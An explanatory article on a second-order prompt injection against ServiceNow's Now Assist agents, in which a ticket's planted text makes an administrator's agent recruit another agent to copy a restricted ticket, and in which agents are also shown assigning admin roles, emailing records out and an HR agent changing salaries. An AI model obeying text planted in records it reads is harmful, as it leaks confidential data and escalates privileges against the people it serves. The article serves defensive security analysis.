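# The ServiceNow Now Assist agent discovery exploit and the default settings behind it

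## ServiceNow's AI agents and how stored text can instruct them

ServiceNow is an American software company, founded in 2003, whose cloud platform large organisations use to run internal services such as IT support, equipment orders, HR questions and approvals. AppOmni (2025), a security firm that sells protection for such platforms, counted 8,400 organisations and 85% of the Fortune 500 among ServiceNow's users. Much of what employees write to their support departments is confidential, so the platform has detailed rules about who may see and change which records. ServiceNow later added AI agents, which read and change these records on an employee's behalf. An agent working for one employee will often read text that a different employee wrote, and in 2025 a security researcher used this to build an attack.

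### Tickets, records and permissions

Help desk work starts with a ticket, and the most common type in ServiceNow is an incident, a report that something has stopped working. According to ServiceNow's *Exploring Incident Management* (2025), any user can file an incident by email, phone, support chat or through an application, and follow it until someone fixes the problem. The service desk gives each incident a category and at least one subcategory, sets its priority based on impact and urgency, and works on it or passes it to someone who can.

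A hypothetical company has a small help desk. Nadia, who works in the warehouse, files a ticket because her barcode scanner has stopped connecting to the network. Owen, a help desk technician, picks it up. Ruth administers the company's whole ServiceNow system. Another ticket in the queue is from the payroll manager, who reported a broken spreadsheet and pasted several colleagues' salaries into the description.

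Both tickets are stored in the same database table, which is a collection of records. ServiceNow's *Table administration* describes a table as a grid in which each record is a row and each field is a column. Nadia's ticket is one row in the incident table. Its fields include her name, the category, the ticket's state (such as open or closed) and a description in her own words. Most of these fields take a value from a short list, but the description field accepts whatever she types.

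Nadia has no business reading the payroll ticket, while Owen may have to. ServiceNow keeps them apart with roles and access control lists. A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator attaches to a user's account. Owen has the role called "itil", after a well-known body of IT support practice, and with it he can open, update and close incidents. Ruth has the role called "admin". As ServiceNow's *System roles* (2026) explains, this role opens all features, functions and data, because administrators can override access rules and pass every role check. ServiceNow advises customers not to hand it out where a narrower role would do. (A customer can still lock administrators out of a particular resource, by means of a special role called "nobody", but somebody has to set that up.)

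ServiceNow's *Explore Access Control Lists* (2026) describes an access control list, or ACL, as a rule that specifies an object, an operation on it and the conditions for allowing that operation. The object may be a whole table, a single field, or a subset of records such as the top-priority incidents. The operation may be creating, reading, writing or deleting. In one of ServiceNow's examples, a user can update an incident only if the user has the itil role and has logged in, and the incident is not closed. To access a field in a record, a user must satisfy both the rule for the table and the rule for the field.

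A user who fails a read rule can't see the object in forms or lists, or fetch it through the programming interfaces. A default script, which ServiceNow reproduces in its scripting documentation, adds another filter. When a user without the itil role opens the list of incidents, the script narrows it to those that the user opened, is the caller for, or is watching. Nadia therefore sees her scanner ticket but not the payroll ticket.

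These checks all examine the account making a request but can't determine whose idea the request was.

### Agents and their tools

Now Assist is ServiceNow's generative AI product and includes the company's AI agents. In May 2026, ServiceNow announced that it was combining Now Assist with two other products, Moveworks and AI Experience, under the name ServiceNow Otto, and that Otto would reach all its products over the following year (ServiceNow, 2026). In 2025 the product was still called Now Assist.

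ServiceNow's *Explore Now Assist AI agents* (2026) defines an AI agent as a set of instructions for a large language model, together with the tools to carry out its tasks. A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. The instructions are ordinary prose, something like a job description. A tool is a specific action, such as looking up a record, changing a record or sending an email.

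The model only produces text, so it can't perform any of these actions itself. When it writes a request for one of its tools, the software around it runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next step, and this repeats until the task is finished. Unlike an ordinary script, an agent doesn't follow a fixed order of steps. The model's output determines which tool runs next and with what inputs.

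Some tools carry more risk than others, and the one that matters most on a help desk is the record operation, which can create, update or look up records. Whoever adds one to an agent also chooses how it runs. ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent* describes a supervised mode, in which the tool needs input from a person while the agent is working, and an autonomous mode, in which it needs none.

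ServiceNow supplies a number of ready-made agents. ServiceNow's *Example AI agent* (2026) describes one that sorts IT incidents by filling in the category, the subcategory and the "configuration item", which is the equipment or software at fault. The record management agent is much more general. It can fetch, update and create records and copy attachments, according to ServiceNow's *Record management AI agent* (2026).

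Agents can also work together. In ServiceNow's example of a password reset, one agent interprets the request, another verifies the account, a third runs a security check and a fourth resets the password. A component called the Orchestrator coordinates them. People can plan such a sequence beforehand, but Now Assist also has a feature called agent discovery, which lets an agent that can't finish a task alone get help from another suitable agent. An agent may therefore have access, through other agents, to tools that nobody gave it.

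Employees mostly use Now Assist through a chat window. ServiceNow's *Now Assist organization and tools* (2026) describes two main ways to reach it. The Virtual Agent is a chat service that a company can offer in its web portals, in mobile apps, and inside Microsoft Teams or Slack. Nadia would use it to ask about her scanner. The Now Assist panel appears in the workspaces where staff handle records, and it typically helps with the record or workflow they have open. Owen could open Nadia's ticket and ask the panel to categorise it.

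By default, an agent uses the permissions of the invoking user, the person whose request sets it to work. According to ServiceNow's *Exploring Now Assist AI agents*, agents perform actions as the logged-in user, and audit logs record what they did. An agent working for Owen can therefore read and change whatever he can, while one working for Nadia has only her narrow view of the incident table. Customers can adjust this. According to the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent products, ServiceNow has separate settings for who can discover or invoke an agent and for what data a running agent can reach.

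This default stops users from using an agent to get round the ACLs that apply to their own account, but it relies on the agent doing what the invoking user asked.

### How a ticket can give orders

When Owen asks the agent to categorise Nadia's ticket, the software joins the agent's standing instructions, which a developer wrote, with Owen's request and the text of the ticket, which Nadia wrote. The model receives them as one long piece of text, called the prompt, and continues it.

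Prompt injection exploits that joining. The term dates to 2022, according to David C's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. He says that developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content then mistakenly treat the model's response as if a robust boundary had kept the two apart. No such boundary exists, because a language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from all the text so far, in the same way whether a sentence came from the developer, Owen or Nadia. A developer can put a heading above the ticket to mark it as data, but the model processes the heading as more text.

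Suppose Nadia is tired of waiting and adds a line to her description saying that any AI agent reading the ticket must first raise the ticket's impact and urgency to the highest level. Under the example rule above, she can't make that change herself because she lacks the itil role, but Owen can. If his agent has a suitable tool and the model treats Nadia's line as part of the task, the ticket moves ahead of others in the queue. The database has worked correctly. It stored valid text in a text field, then accepted an update from an account with the right role.

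Whether the instructions in Nadia's ticket work depends on the model, the wording and, to some extent, luck. Administrators can also set ServiceNow's filter, Now Assist Guardian, to log or block suspected prompt injections. But if one attempt fails, Nadia can easily file another ticket with different wording.

The harm an injection can do depends heavily on who wrote the text and who started the agent. In a direct injection, the attacker does both by typing instructions to the model. For example, Nadia might open the Virtual Agent chat and tell it to forget its instructions and show her the payroll ticket. The model may well comply and call the tool that looks up records. But by default, ServiceNow runs the lookup under Nadia's account, so the ACLs block it just as they would if she tried to open the ticket herself.

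An attacker using indirect injection needs no access to the model, only a place to leave text that the model will later read. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs, where a candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) examined such attacks on real applications at a time when companies were connecting language models to search engines, office software and plugins almost daily, and argued that these integrations lacked adequate guardrails and safety evaluations. The problem has persisted through several generations of models. In November 2026 The Hacker News reported on its *Prompt Injection* page that, in a laboratory demonstration, a malicious web page had extracted a user's private conversations from Meta's Muse assistant without triggering any approval prompt.

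AppOmni calls what could happen at Nadia's company second-order prompt injection. It is a form of indirect injection in which the planted text sits in a business record, inside the organisation's own system, until a colleague's agent reads it, which may be minutes or months later. Planting the text takes only an ordinary account and a form that anyone may fill in. The colleague may have far greater permissions than the person who planted it. If Ruth's agent reads Nadia's ticket, it does so with an administrator's account. If the ticket contained an instruction to open the payroll record, the ACLs would treat the agent's request as Ruth's and allow it.

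AppOmni considers an agent particularly susceptible if its task involves reading a field filled in by someone other than the user who invoked it. This describes many help desk agents, because most help desk work involves reading what other people have written, and keeping agents away from that text would rule out most of their tasks.

The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Anley (2002), in *New SQL Injection Whitepaper*, used "second-order" for the delayed version, in which an application stores the hostile text harmlessly and runs it only when the text is used later. For example, a specially written username can make a routine password change overwrite the administrator's password.

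The language-model version doesn't have a settled name yet. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a closely related attack, "cross-session stored prompt injection", in agents that keep memories and files from one session to the next. They compare it to stored cross-site scripting, where a website saves an attacker's code and serves it to later visitors. The comparison fits the help desk fairly well, since Nadia's ticket corresponds to the saved code and Ruth to a later visitor.

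Aaron Costello, who then led security research at AppOmni, found that text planted in a ServiceNow ticket could make one Now Assist agent call on another and use the second agent's tools for the attacker. AppOmni published his account on 19 November 2025, the same day it launched a product to detect such attacks. ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation.

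## How a planted ticket made one agent recruit another

Costello reproduced the help desk problem on a small scale with two accounts. One was an administrator's account, which could use AI agents through a chat channel, and the other was an ordinary account, which could create tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. AppOmni's article *When AI Turns on Its Team* describes two tickets. INC0000001 contained sensitive text that the ACLs hid from the ordinary user. INC0000002 belonged to the ordinary user, and its description contained planted instructions. After Costello, acting as the administrator, set an agent to work on INC0000002, the sensitive text appeared in that ticket, where the ordinary user could read it.

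At the hypothetical company, the ordinary user would be Nadia, the administrator would be Ruth, and INC0000001 would be the payroll ticket.

### The two agents

Both agents came ready-made from ServiceNow, and only the administrator could use the channel where Costello deployed them. One was the agent that categorises incidents. ServiceNow publishes this agent's instructions as a guide for customers who want to write their own. In the October 2025 version, the agent fetches the incident, picks a category, subcategory and configuration item, shows the user its choices with a reason for each, and then updates the record. The instructions prohibit asking the user for input, so the agent makes the update immediately after showing its recommendation. The update covers three fields, which don't include the description.

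The other was the record management agent. According to AppOmni, it could read, create and update records in any "child" of the task table. A child table extends another table, so it has all the parent's fields and adds some of its own, according to ServiceNow's *Data management*. The incident table extends the task table, so the agent could read and update any incident.

ServiceNow's August 2026 documentation, which covers a later version than the one Costello used, lists eleven tools for this agent, including some for finding out which task tables exist and what fields a table has. In the documented workflow, the agent fetches a record, shows it to the user and makes changes only if the user approves.

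Costello's test depended on connecting two agents, neither of which looks alarming on its own. The categorising agent reads text from anyone who can file a ticket, but it can change very little. The record management agent can change a great deal, but the administrator normally decides what it works on.

### What the planted text asked for

AppOmni gives only the approximate wording of the planted text. It was an instruction for any agent reading the ticket to look up the description of INC0000001 and copy it into the description of INC0000002 before returning to its original task. If the agent couldn't do this itself, it could look for other agents that could.

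The text was in ordinary English. It described the copying as a step towards completing the administrator's request and contained no instruction to abandon that request, which probably made it easier for the model to treat the planted text as part of the job. The administrator could also still get the result they had asked for, so they had less reason to look into what else had happened. ServiceNow's injection filter was on throughout the test.

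Because of the offer of outside help, the attacker didn't need to know which other agents the company had or how to reach them. The attacker did need the number of a ticket worth reading. But the two tickets in the test have consecutive numbers, and anyone who files a ticket can see its number and guess others nearby. An attacker who guessed wouldn't know what was in the other tickets and might have to copy several before finding anything useful.

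### From a routine request to a copied ticket

The following order of events draws on AppOmni's description of the agents, the components that connect them and the final result, and on ServiceNow's documentation of how an agent normally gets help.

The administrator asks for routine work on INC0000002, most likely categorising it. The categorising agent calls the tool that fetches the incident, and the software adds the ticket's contents, including the planted text, to the model's input. The model then follows the planted text instead of choosing a category. It tries to copy a description from one ticket to another, but the agent has no tool for writing to the description field.

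When an agent gets stuck, two Now Assist components can get it help. The AiA ReAct ("reasoning and acting") Engine passes information between agents and assigns tasks. When the engine needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one. It can only choose discoverable agents in the team associated with the channel where the conversation began. By default, both of Costello's agents met those conditions.

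ServiceNow's *Understand AI agents*, updated in September 2026, divides the work slightly differently, with the Orchestrator as the central system that agents use when they run into difficulties and ReAct as the prompt it works with. In either description, the user doesn't have to name the second agent or even know that it exists. AppOmni writes that most users, and even platform administrators, don't realise the two components are there.

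In the test, the search led to the record management agent, which copied the description of INC0000001 into INC0000002. The categorising agent could then finish its original task. The record management agent may never have received the planted text. A request from another agent to read one ticket and update a second would have been enough, and ServiceNow built it to handle such requests. According to AppOmni, such attacks succeed only when the tools run autonomously, which implies that the administrator didn't have to approve the change.

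The table below follows the same events through the database. It shows whose account each action ran under and what check applied.

| Action | Account | Tool | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| File INC0000002 with the planted text | Ordinary user | Ticket form | May this user create an incident? Yes |
| Read INC0000002 | Administrator | Categorising agent's lookup | May this user read the ticket? Yes |
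| Find another agent | Administrator | Orchestrator's search | Is the agent discoverable and in the same team? Yes |
| Read INC0000001 | Administrator | Record management agent's lookup | May this user read the ticket? Yes (the ordinary user may not) |
| Write to INC0000002 | Administrator | Record management agent's update | May this user change the ticket? Yes |
| Open INC0000002 | Ordinary user | Ticket form | May this user read the ticket? Yes, as its owner |

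Every access check was correct for the account it checked. The administrator was entitled to read INC0000001, and the ordinary user INC0000002. But a ticket's ACL controls who can read that ticket and has no effect on where its text goes afterwards. Once the restricted text was copied into INC0000002, that ticket's ACL controlled who could read the copy.

Restricting the agents to the administrator did not stop this attack, because the ordinary user never needed to open the chat. The restriction also guaranteed that anyone who triggered the planted text through the chat would have an administrator's permissions.

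### Who had the low privileges

Some press coverage, such as TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, described "low-privileged agents" recruiting "higher-privileged ones". In TechRadar's example, a "Workflow Triage Agent" passes a request to a "Data Retrieval Agent", but neither agent appears in AppOmni's account. AppOmni is partly to blame for the confusion, because its conclusion also mentions low-privileged agents passing tasks to more powerful ones.

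In Costello's test, a low-privileged user wrote the ticket and an administrator invoked the first agent, so both agents had the administrator's permissions. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* correctly described the parties as a low-privileged user and a higher-privileged user's agents.

Under the administrator's account, the categorising agent had permission to change the description of INC0000002, but ServiceNow had given it no tool for doing so. The record management agent could make the change. The categorising agent may have been able to read INC0000001 unaided, since it already had a tool for fetching incidents. The Hacker News came close to describing this when it wrote that a benign agent could recruit "a more potent agent".

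If ServiceNow had barred agents from recruiting others with greater permissions than their own, the rule would still have allowed this recruitment, because the two agents had identical permissions. The attacker had already gained the use of the administrator's permissions when an agent working for the administrator read the planted text and acted on it.

### Assigning the admin role and sending email

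Copying one ticket is a fairly modest result. AppOmni reports two more serious ones, but spends only a sentence or so on each.

Costello used "more complex prompts" to get an agent to assign roles to a malicious user, including the admin role. An attacker with that role would no longer need planted tickets, because they could log in and read or change almost anything directly. Owen's account should be enough for copying a ticket if he has access to the same agents, but granting the admin role would require someone with more privileges, like Ruth, to trigger the planted text.

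AppOmni doesn't say which agent or tool assigned the role, and its description of the record management agent doesn't make this clear. Granting a role in ServiceNow means creating a record in a table that links users to roles. That table isn't a child of the task table, so an agent limited to the task table's children couldn't add records to it. But AppOmni wrote in a later article that the record management agent's tool for creating records worked on arbitrary tables. If so, that agent could have assigned the role by itself.

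The later article concerns BodySnatcher, a separate flaw that let an outsider impersonate any ServiceNow user with only an email address. Willing (2026), in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*, points out that it required no clever prompt injection. In the BodySnatcher demonstration, the tool for creating records was in supervised mode, and the agent asked for confirmation before each change. Costello, who was impersonating the administrator, approved them. ServiceNow fixed the flaw in October 2025 and removed the record management agent from customers' systems.

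Someone who plants a ticket can't do that, because the agent's question would go to the real administrator. So if the role assignment in the earlier test used the same tool, either somebody had set it to run autonomously or the administrator approved the change. AppOmni doesn't say which, and Costello may have used another agent. ServiceNow's *AI agents and agentic workflows in Simplified IT Service Management* lists a ready-made agent that manages groups and role assignments, though nothing connects it to his test.

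On a ServiceNow system set up to send mail, Costello could send the contents of records to an outside address. In the two-ticket version, the stolen text stays inside ServiceNow, and the attacker has to log in to read it. Once the text has been emailed out, ServiceNow's access rules no longer protect it. AppOmni doesn't name the agent that sent the messages, but ServiceNow's catalogue includes an email agent with tools to write and send them.

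AppOmni also lists deletion among the actions that Costello's agents carried out, but it gives no example. It mentions only that the record management agent can read, create and update records. AppOmni says the possible impact depends on the tools a team's agents have, so a company would need to examine its own agents to work out what an attacker could do.

### Limits of the published evidence

AppOmni doesn't report how many times Costello tried the attack, how often it worked, which product version he tested, or which of the two available language models his agents used. The same text can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so these omissions make it hard to judge how likely an attack is to work elsewhere. The test shows that the sequence is possible, at least under the conditions he set up.

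Even a low success rate could be enough for a patient attacker. If a planted ticket worked only 2% of the time and agents read fifty of them, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. This assumes the attempts are independent, which they wouldn't quite be if the tickets used similar wording. A person might also notice fifty tickets addressed to AI agents.

Some evidence from outside AppOmni supports the result. ServiceNow called the behaviour intended, which it would hardly have done if the behaviour didn't occur. Its own security team also apparently achieved something similar in 2025. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) reports that the team got an agent built for routine HR requests to change employees' salaries. The agent had access to a function that could write to the salary database, although it wasn't supposed to use it.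 The article relays an interview that ServiceNow's chief technology officer, Pat Casey, gave to Analytics India Magazine, and doesn't mention a second agent. It therefore supports the general claim that prompts can misdirect these agents, but not the claim that one agent can recruit another.

No public report seems to describe a real attack that used a planted record to make one ServiceNow agent recruit another. The AI Agent Index mentions AppOmni's work under known incidents, but labels it "risk research, not an incident report".

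In *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in June that someone had apparently abused a separate bug, in an API endpoint (an address where other programs send requests), to get at ServiceNow customers' data. That bug is a conventional software flaw, and exploiting it doesn't involve persuading an agent to do anything. ServiceNow said in January 2026 that it was unaware of anyone exploiting BodySnatcher against customers, but that statement doesn't cover planted tickets.

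Surveys don't help much either. *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026) describes a poll that ServiceNow published in October, but the agent-related incidents in the poll could be almost anything. The article's prominent examples are agents that escaped from test environments at OpenAI and similar cases at Anthropic and Meta.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has tried the attack, because a successful one might be hard to notice. ServiceNow's logs name individual agents, but they would only show one of the administrator's own agents making a change that the administrator had permission to make. The planted instructions might also be gone, because Costello's text told the agent to update the description of INC0000002, where the text was stored. If the update replaced the whole field, it erased the instructions, and an investigator would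 need an earlier version of the ticket to find them.

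## The settings the attack needed, and which were defaults

Costello's test worked only because several settings had particular values. AppOmni writes that customers could control all of them, such as how someone sets up an agent's tools and the defaults of the channel where the agents run. Only the second example is explicitly about defaults, so it isn't clear that the attack would work on a system with all its original settings.

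These defaults expose a company only after an administrator has switched on agents and published them, which means offering them through a chat assistant. At the hypothetical company, Ruth would have to do this for each agent. ServiceNow's *AI Agents FAQ & Troubleshooting* (2025) tells administrators to turn on the Virtual Agent option for each agent they want to use there. In a practical exercise from August 2025, Estéfano, a ServiceNow employee, has readers switch on a ready-made agent by hand.

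The table covers what happens after Ruth publishes both agents. The last column is inferred from how the settings work, because AppOmni didn't report testing each change separately.

| Setting | What it controls | Value in November 2025 | Value in later documentation | Would changing it stop the two-ticket attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Which language model runs the agents | Now LLM or Azure OpenAI (accounts differ); both supported discovery | Azure OpenAI | Only if the new model doesn't support discovery |
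| Team | Which agents can call on one another | One team for all agents in the same assistant | No default given | Yes, if no agent left in the team can make the change |
| Discoverable | Whether the Orchestrator can find an agent | On when someone publishes the agent | On in the assistants an administrator selects | Yes, if it is off for every agent that can make the change |
| Tool execution mode | Whether a person must approve a tool's action | Unknown for the two ready-made agents | Supervised for newly added tools | Yes, unless the administrator approves the copying |
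| Override property | Whether supervised tools run autonomously anyway | Off | Off | No, it already has the safer value |
| Router property | Whether Virtual Agent can use AI agents | Probably "router decision" | "Router decision" | Yes, but only in Virtual Agent, and it turns off every agent there |

### What discovery requires

Discovery needs a language model that supports it. AppOmni writes that customers could choose either ServiceNow's own Now LLM service or an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Both supported discovery without extra setup.

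AppOmni names Now LLM as the default, but ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists "azure_openai" as the default provider for AI agents. That page belongs to the software release that was current when AppOmni published, and the reference page for the following release, ServiceNow (2025), lists the same default.

The two accounts may describe different settings. AppOmni refers to the model that agents use in "conversational experiences", while ServiceNow's property covers AI agents in general. According to ServiceNow's FAQ, the software that coordinates agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by default in December 2025, while individual tools could use Now LLM. The default may also have changed during the year. The disagreement doesn't affect whether discovery was available, but anyone repeating Costello's test would need to know which model he used.

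By then, customers could also choose Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, according to ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management (ITSM) agentic* (2025), which was updated the day before AppOmni's article came out. AppOmni doesn't say whether discovery works with either. For Azure OpenAI customers, the Orchestrator's default has since changed to a newer model, GPT-5.4, according to ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI Agents release notes* (2026).

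The two agents must also be in the same team. When an administrator deploys agents to the same assistant, ServiceNow puts them in one team by default, and AppOmni writes that users often don't realise this. Such assistants include the standard Virtual Agent and the Now Assist Developer panel.

ServiceNow also uses teams in agentic workflows, which are processes planned in advance for several agents. The person building a workflow has to list the team's members, according to ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide*, and so has at least thought about which agents should work together. But Ruth may have put two agents in the same assistant just because the same staff use both.

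Finally, the agent that provides help must be discoverable. AppOmni reports that ServiceNow made agents discoverable by default when they were published. Ruth could therefore meet all three conditions by publishing two agents to one assistant, without opening any setting about cooperation between agents.

### What "discoverable" means in the documentation

Ruth might well look up the Discoverable setting before deciding whether to leave it on. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* (August 2025) says that a discoverable agent "is invoked when matched with a user's utterance". For example, if Owen types that he wants to update a ticket, the software can choose an agent that updates tickets. The page doesn't mention requests from other agents.

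In Costello's test, the planted text, not the administrator's request, created the need for the record management agent. A reader of ServiceNow's definition would not expect the setting to allow this.

AppOmni reports that ServiceNow updated its on-platform documentation after hearing about the attack. But ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* (March 2026) still defines "discoverable" in the same words. ServiceNow may have updated help text inside the product or a different page.

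Another ServiceNow page, *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* (2025), describes a scheduling mode for cases where one agent needs another's help. ServiceNow updated that page on 24 October 2025, almost four weeks before AppOmni published. An administrator who read both pages could have worked out that discoverable agents might receive requests from other agents. But AppOmni had contacted ServiceNow before publishing, so the October page may already reflect AppOmni's findings.

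The Discoverable toggle also seems to control access for both users and other agents. If Ruth turns it off for the record management agent, the Orchestrator can't offer that agent to the categorising agent, but by ServiceNow's definition, Owen can't reach it by typing a request either. The Assistant Designer page lists no separate toggle for requests from the company's own agents.

ServiceNow is more cautious about agents from other companies. Its August 2026 page on the record management agent describes a separate setting that lets third-party agents use it, and that setting is off by default.

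Two other changes restrict who can use an agent. Since a 2025 update, ServiceNow has required administrators to choose who can discover and use each agent before finishing its setup. According to the 2026 release notes, newly activated ServiceNow systems deny access to agents by default, whereas earlier releases allowed it. Neither change would have stopped Costello's test, because the person using the agents was an administrator who was supposed to have access.

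Even with all three conditions met, one agent won't necessarily find another. The Orchestrator has to match a request to an agent's description, and according to ServiceNow's FAQ, missing or inaccurate descriptions cause most error messages stating that no agents are available. The record management agent was probably an easy match, since the planted instructions were to fetch and update records.

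In a 2026 thread on ServiceNow's forum, *How to invoke one AI Agent from another AI Agent in Virtual*, a customer reported that their main agent didn't pass requests to specialised agents in Virtual Agent, including one for incidents, even when told to invoke them. Another user suggested giving the main agent a tool that runs a separate automated process, which then calls the specialised agent.

This is weak evidence that discovery is less reliable than AppOmni's account implies, or that ServiceNow has since changed it. The customer didn't report which model the agents used, or whether the agents were discoverable or on the same team. Costello may also have used a different channel from the customer. AppOmni says only that his was a conversational channel the administrator could access.

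### Whether the tools ran without approval

In supervised mode, these attacks can succeed only if an administrator approves a harmful action by mistake, so AppOmni's claim that they succeed only with autonomous tools is slightly too strong. Whether the attack worked with default settings therefore depends on how ServiceNow had set up the tools of its ready-made agents. The most important is the record management agent's update tool, which changed the ticket. Neither AppOmni's article nor ServiceNow's page on the agent gives the tool's execution mode.

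Tools that customers add appear to be supervised by default. ServiceNow's *AiAgent*, a reference page for developers, calls the two modes "copilot" and "autopilot", evidently meaning supervised and autonomous, and gives copilot as the default. The *Building AI Agents Guide* gives the same default for whole workflows. ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* (2026) describes supervised mode as an option administrators can choose for sensitive or critical actions.

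Some of ServiceNow's own examples are less cautious. The developer page includes a complete sample agent that collects news articles. All three of its tools are on autopilot, so anyone who copies the sample gets a tool that saves articles to the database without human approval. Estéfano's exercise is more careful. It has readers choose autonomous mode for a script that only logs a message, and supervised mode for a tool that creates a change request.

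ServiceNow may have configured the tools it supplied differently from the default for a new tool. The categorising agent's tools were probably autonomous, since ServiceNow prohibited that agent from asking for input and it would be odd if the software then stopped for approval. But the instructions and the execution mode are separate settings, so the instructions don't confirm this. The categorising agent also didn't do the copying, so its settings don't show whether the tools used for copying were autonomous.

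The evidence is mixed on whether the record management agent had its default settings. AppOmni calls it an "OOTB" (out-of-the-box) agent, which suggests that Costello used it as supplied. According to ServiceNow's November 2025 page on its IT support agents, agent records are read-only by default. The 2026 release notes also list adding or removing tools in built-in agents as a new feature, so customers probably had little freedom to edit those agents before. If Costello used the original agent and couldn't edit it, and AppOmni is right that the attack needs autonomous tools, then ServiceNow must have supplied the update tool in autonomous mode.

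On the other hand, ServiceNow's documented workflow for this agent requires the user's approval before any change, and its tool for creating records was in supervised mode in the BodySnatcher demonstration. AppOmni also mentions "tool setup options" separately from the channel's defaults, which suggests someone had to choose autonomous mode.

These facts could all be true. ServiceNow could have required approval for creating records but not for updating them. Costello could also have used a copy of a ready-made agent. Estéfano shows that making a copy takes only a few clicks and that the customer can edit it. AppOmni might still have called the copy an out-of-the-box agent, since its instructions and tools came from ServiceNow.

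A customer may have been able to change an original agent by accident. Estéfano warns that, in the version he used, modifying a tool in a copied agent also modified it in the original. It isn't clear whether this included the execution mode, which, according to the developer page, is set in the record linking an agent to a tool rather than in the tool itself. If it did, switching a tool to autonomous mode in an experimental copy would also have made it autonomous in the original agent that staff were using.

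Default settings therefore let one agent recruit the other. The complete attack may also have worked with default settings, but that depends on an update tool's original mode, which neither company has published.

### The override and router properties

The ServiceNow system property `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override` can cancel supervised mode. "Use case" is an older name for an agentic workflow. AppOmni and both versions of ServiceNow's property reference list the default as false, so the approval step stays in place unless an administrator changes the property.

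AppOmni and ServiceNow describe the override property's effect a little differently. According to AppOmni, setting it to true makes any agent with at least one autonomous tool run all its tools autonomously. If so, an administrator who had let the record management agent look up tickets on its own would also let it change them on its own by turning on the override. ServiceNow says the property makes whole workflows run autonomously. Costello deployed his agents to a chat channel, and AppOmni doesn't mention a workflow, so under ServiceNow's description the property might not have affected his test.

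Leaving the override off keeps the setting someone chose for each tool, so it doesn't protect against a tool that is already autonomous.

Another property, `sn_nowassist_va.router_redirect_va_agentic`, determines whether Virtual Agent can discover AI agents. Its default is ROUTER_DECISION, which presumably leaves the choice to the component that routes each request. If an administrator sets it to NEVER, Virtual Agent still answers questions but doesn't use AI agents. The two-ticket attack would then fail in Virtual Agent because the categorising agent wouldn't run.

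That stops agents from recruiting one another, but the company also loses every legitimate use of agents in Virtual Agent. ServiceNow doesn't describe the property as applying to the Now Assist panel, where Owen and Ruth would normally handle tickets. The property's default value at the time of AppOmni's article is also slightly uncertain. The reference page that gives the default is dated October 2025 but uses the product's 2026 name, Otto, so someone must have edited at least part of it later.

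Other defaults limit how often an agent can act. An agent can use the same tool at most seven times in a row, and ServiceNow aborts further runs after five matching updates to the same record within 15 minutes. In 2026 ServiceNow also added a "kill switch" for agents that start repeatedly on the same records. According to the release notes, it disables such agents automatically, but according to the property reference, it only gives a warning by default. These limits can stop loops and save money, but copying INC0000001 takes only one extra read and one write.

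### Whether the attack needs discovery at all

Suppose Ruth prevents agents from recruiting one another, then asks the record management agent to update INC0000002. The agent first fetches the ticket, so the planted text becomes part of the model's input. The agent already has tools to read INC0000001 and change INC0000002. If the model follows the planted text and the update tool runs autonomously, the agent can copy the restricted description without another agent's help.

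The attacker could use the same wording, because Costello's text mentioned other agents only as a fallback, and the access checks would give the same results. AppOmni doesn't report a test with a single agent, but no step in this sequence requires a second one. When ServiceNow's security team got an HR agent to change salaries in 2025, the team also seems to have needed only that agent.

Agents that can both read and change tickets are ordinary. The *Building AI Agents Guide* gives "Look up and update an incident" as an example of a job for one agent with several tools, because both actions use the same table. By default, an agent can have up to 20 tools. A company could therefore turn off discovery everywhere and still have individual agents with everything an attacker needs.

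Discovery was necessary in Costello's test only because the administrator started with the categorising agent, which had no tool for changing a description. More generally, discovery increases the number of agents through which an attack can start. Suppose Ruth has published ten agents to one assistant, and eight of them read tickets but only one of those can also change a description. Without discovery, a planted ticket can lead to a copied description only if someone uses that one agent on it, whereas with discovery the attack could start from any of the eight.

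Discovery also lets an attacker combine tools when no single agent has all of them. For example, one agent might be able to read HR cases and another to send email. An attacker could plant text that gets the first agent to retrieve the information and the second to email it out, provided that the agents share a team and their tools run autonomously.

This makes it harder for Ruth to judge an agent by its own list of tools. She might check the categorising agent in March and approve it because it can change only three fields. If she publishes the record management agent to the same assistant in June, the categorising agent can use it to rewrite almost any ticket, even though nobody has changed the categorising agent's settings since March.

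## ServiceNow's position that the behaviour was intended

AppOmni took its findings to ServiceNow before publishing them, but ServiceNow's reply is public only through AppOmni's account. Costello writes that he contacted ServiceNow's "security team(s)" and confirmed that "these behaviors were intended". He doesn't quote the reply, name anyone who sent it or say what he asked. The wording of his question matters because he had found a combination of behaviours, and ServiceNow may have been defending only some of them.

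### How the reply became public

The Hacker News (2025) reported that ServiceNow said the system works as intended, but quoted no spokesperson. In January 2026, CyberScoop wrote that ServiceNow had confirmed the behaviours were "intentional design choices", also without quoting the company. Both outlets could have been paraphrasing AppOmni, so their articles are weak evidence of ServiceNow's position. ServiceNow doesn't appear to have published a statement about the planted-ticket test, although it publicly disclosed BodySnatcher, the impersonation flaw that AppOmni found in the same product.

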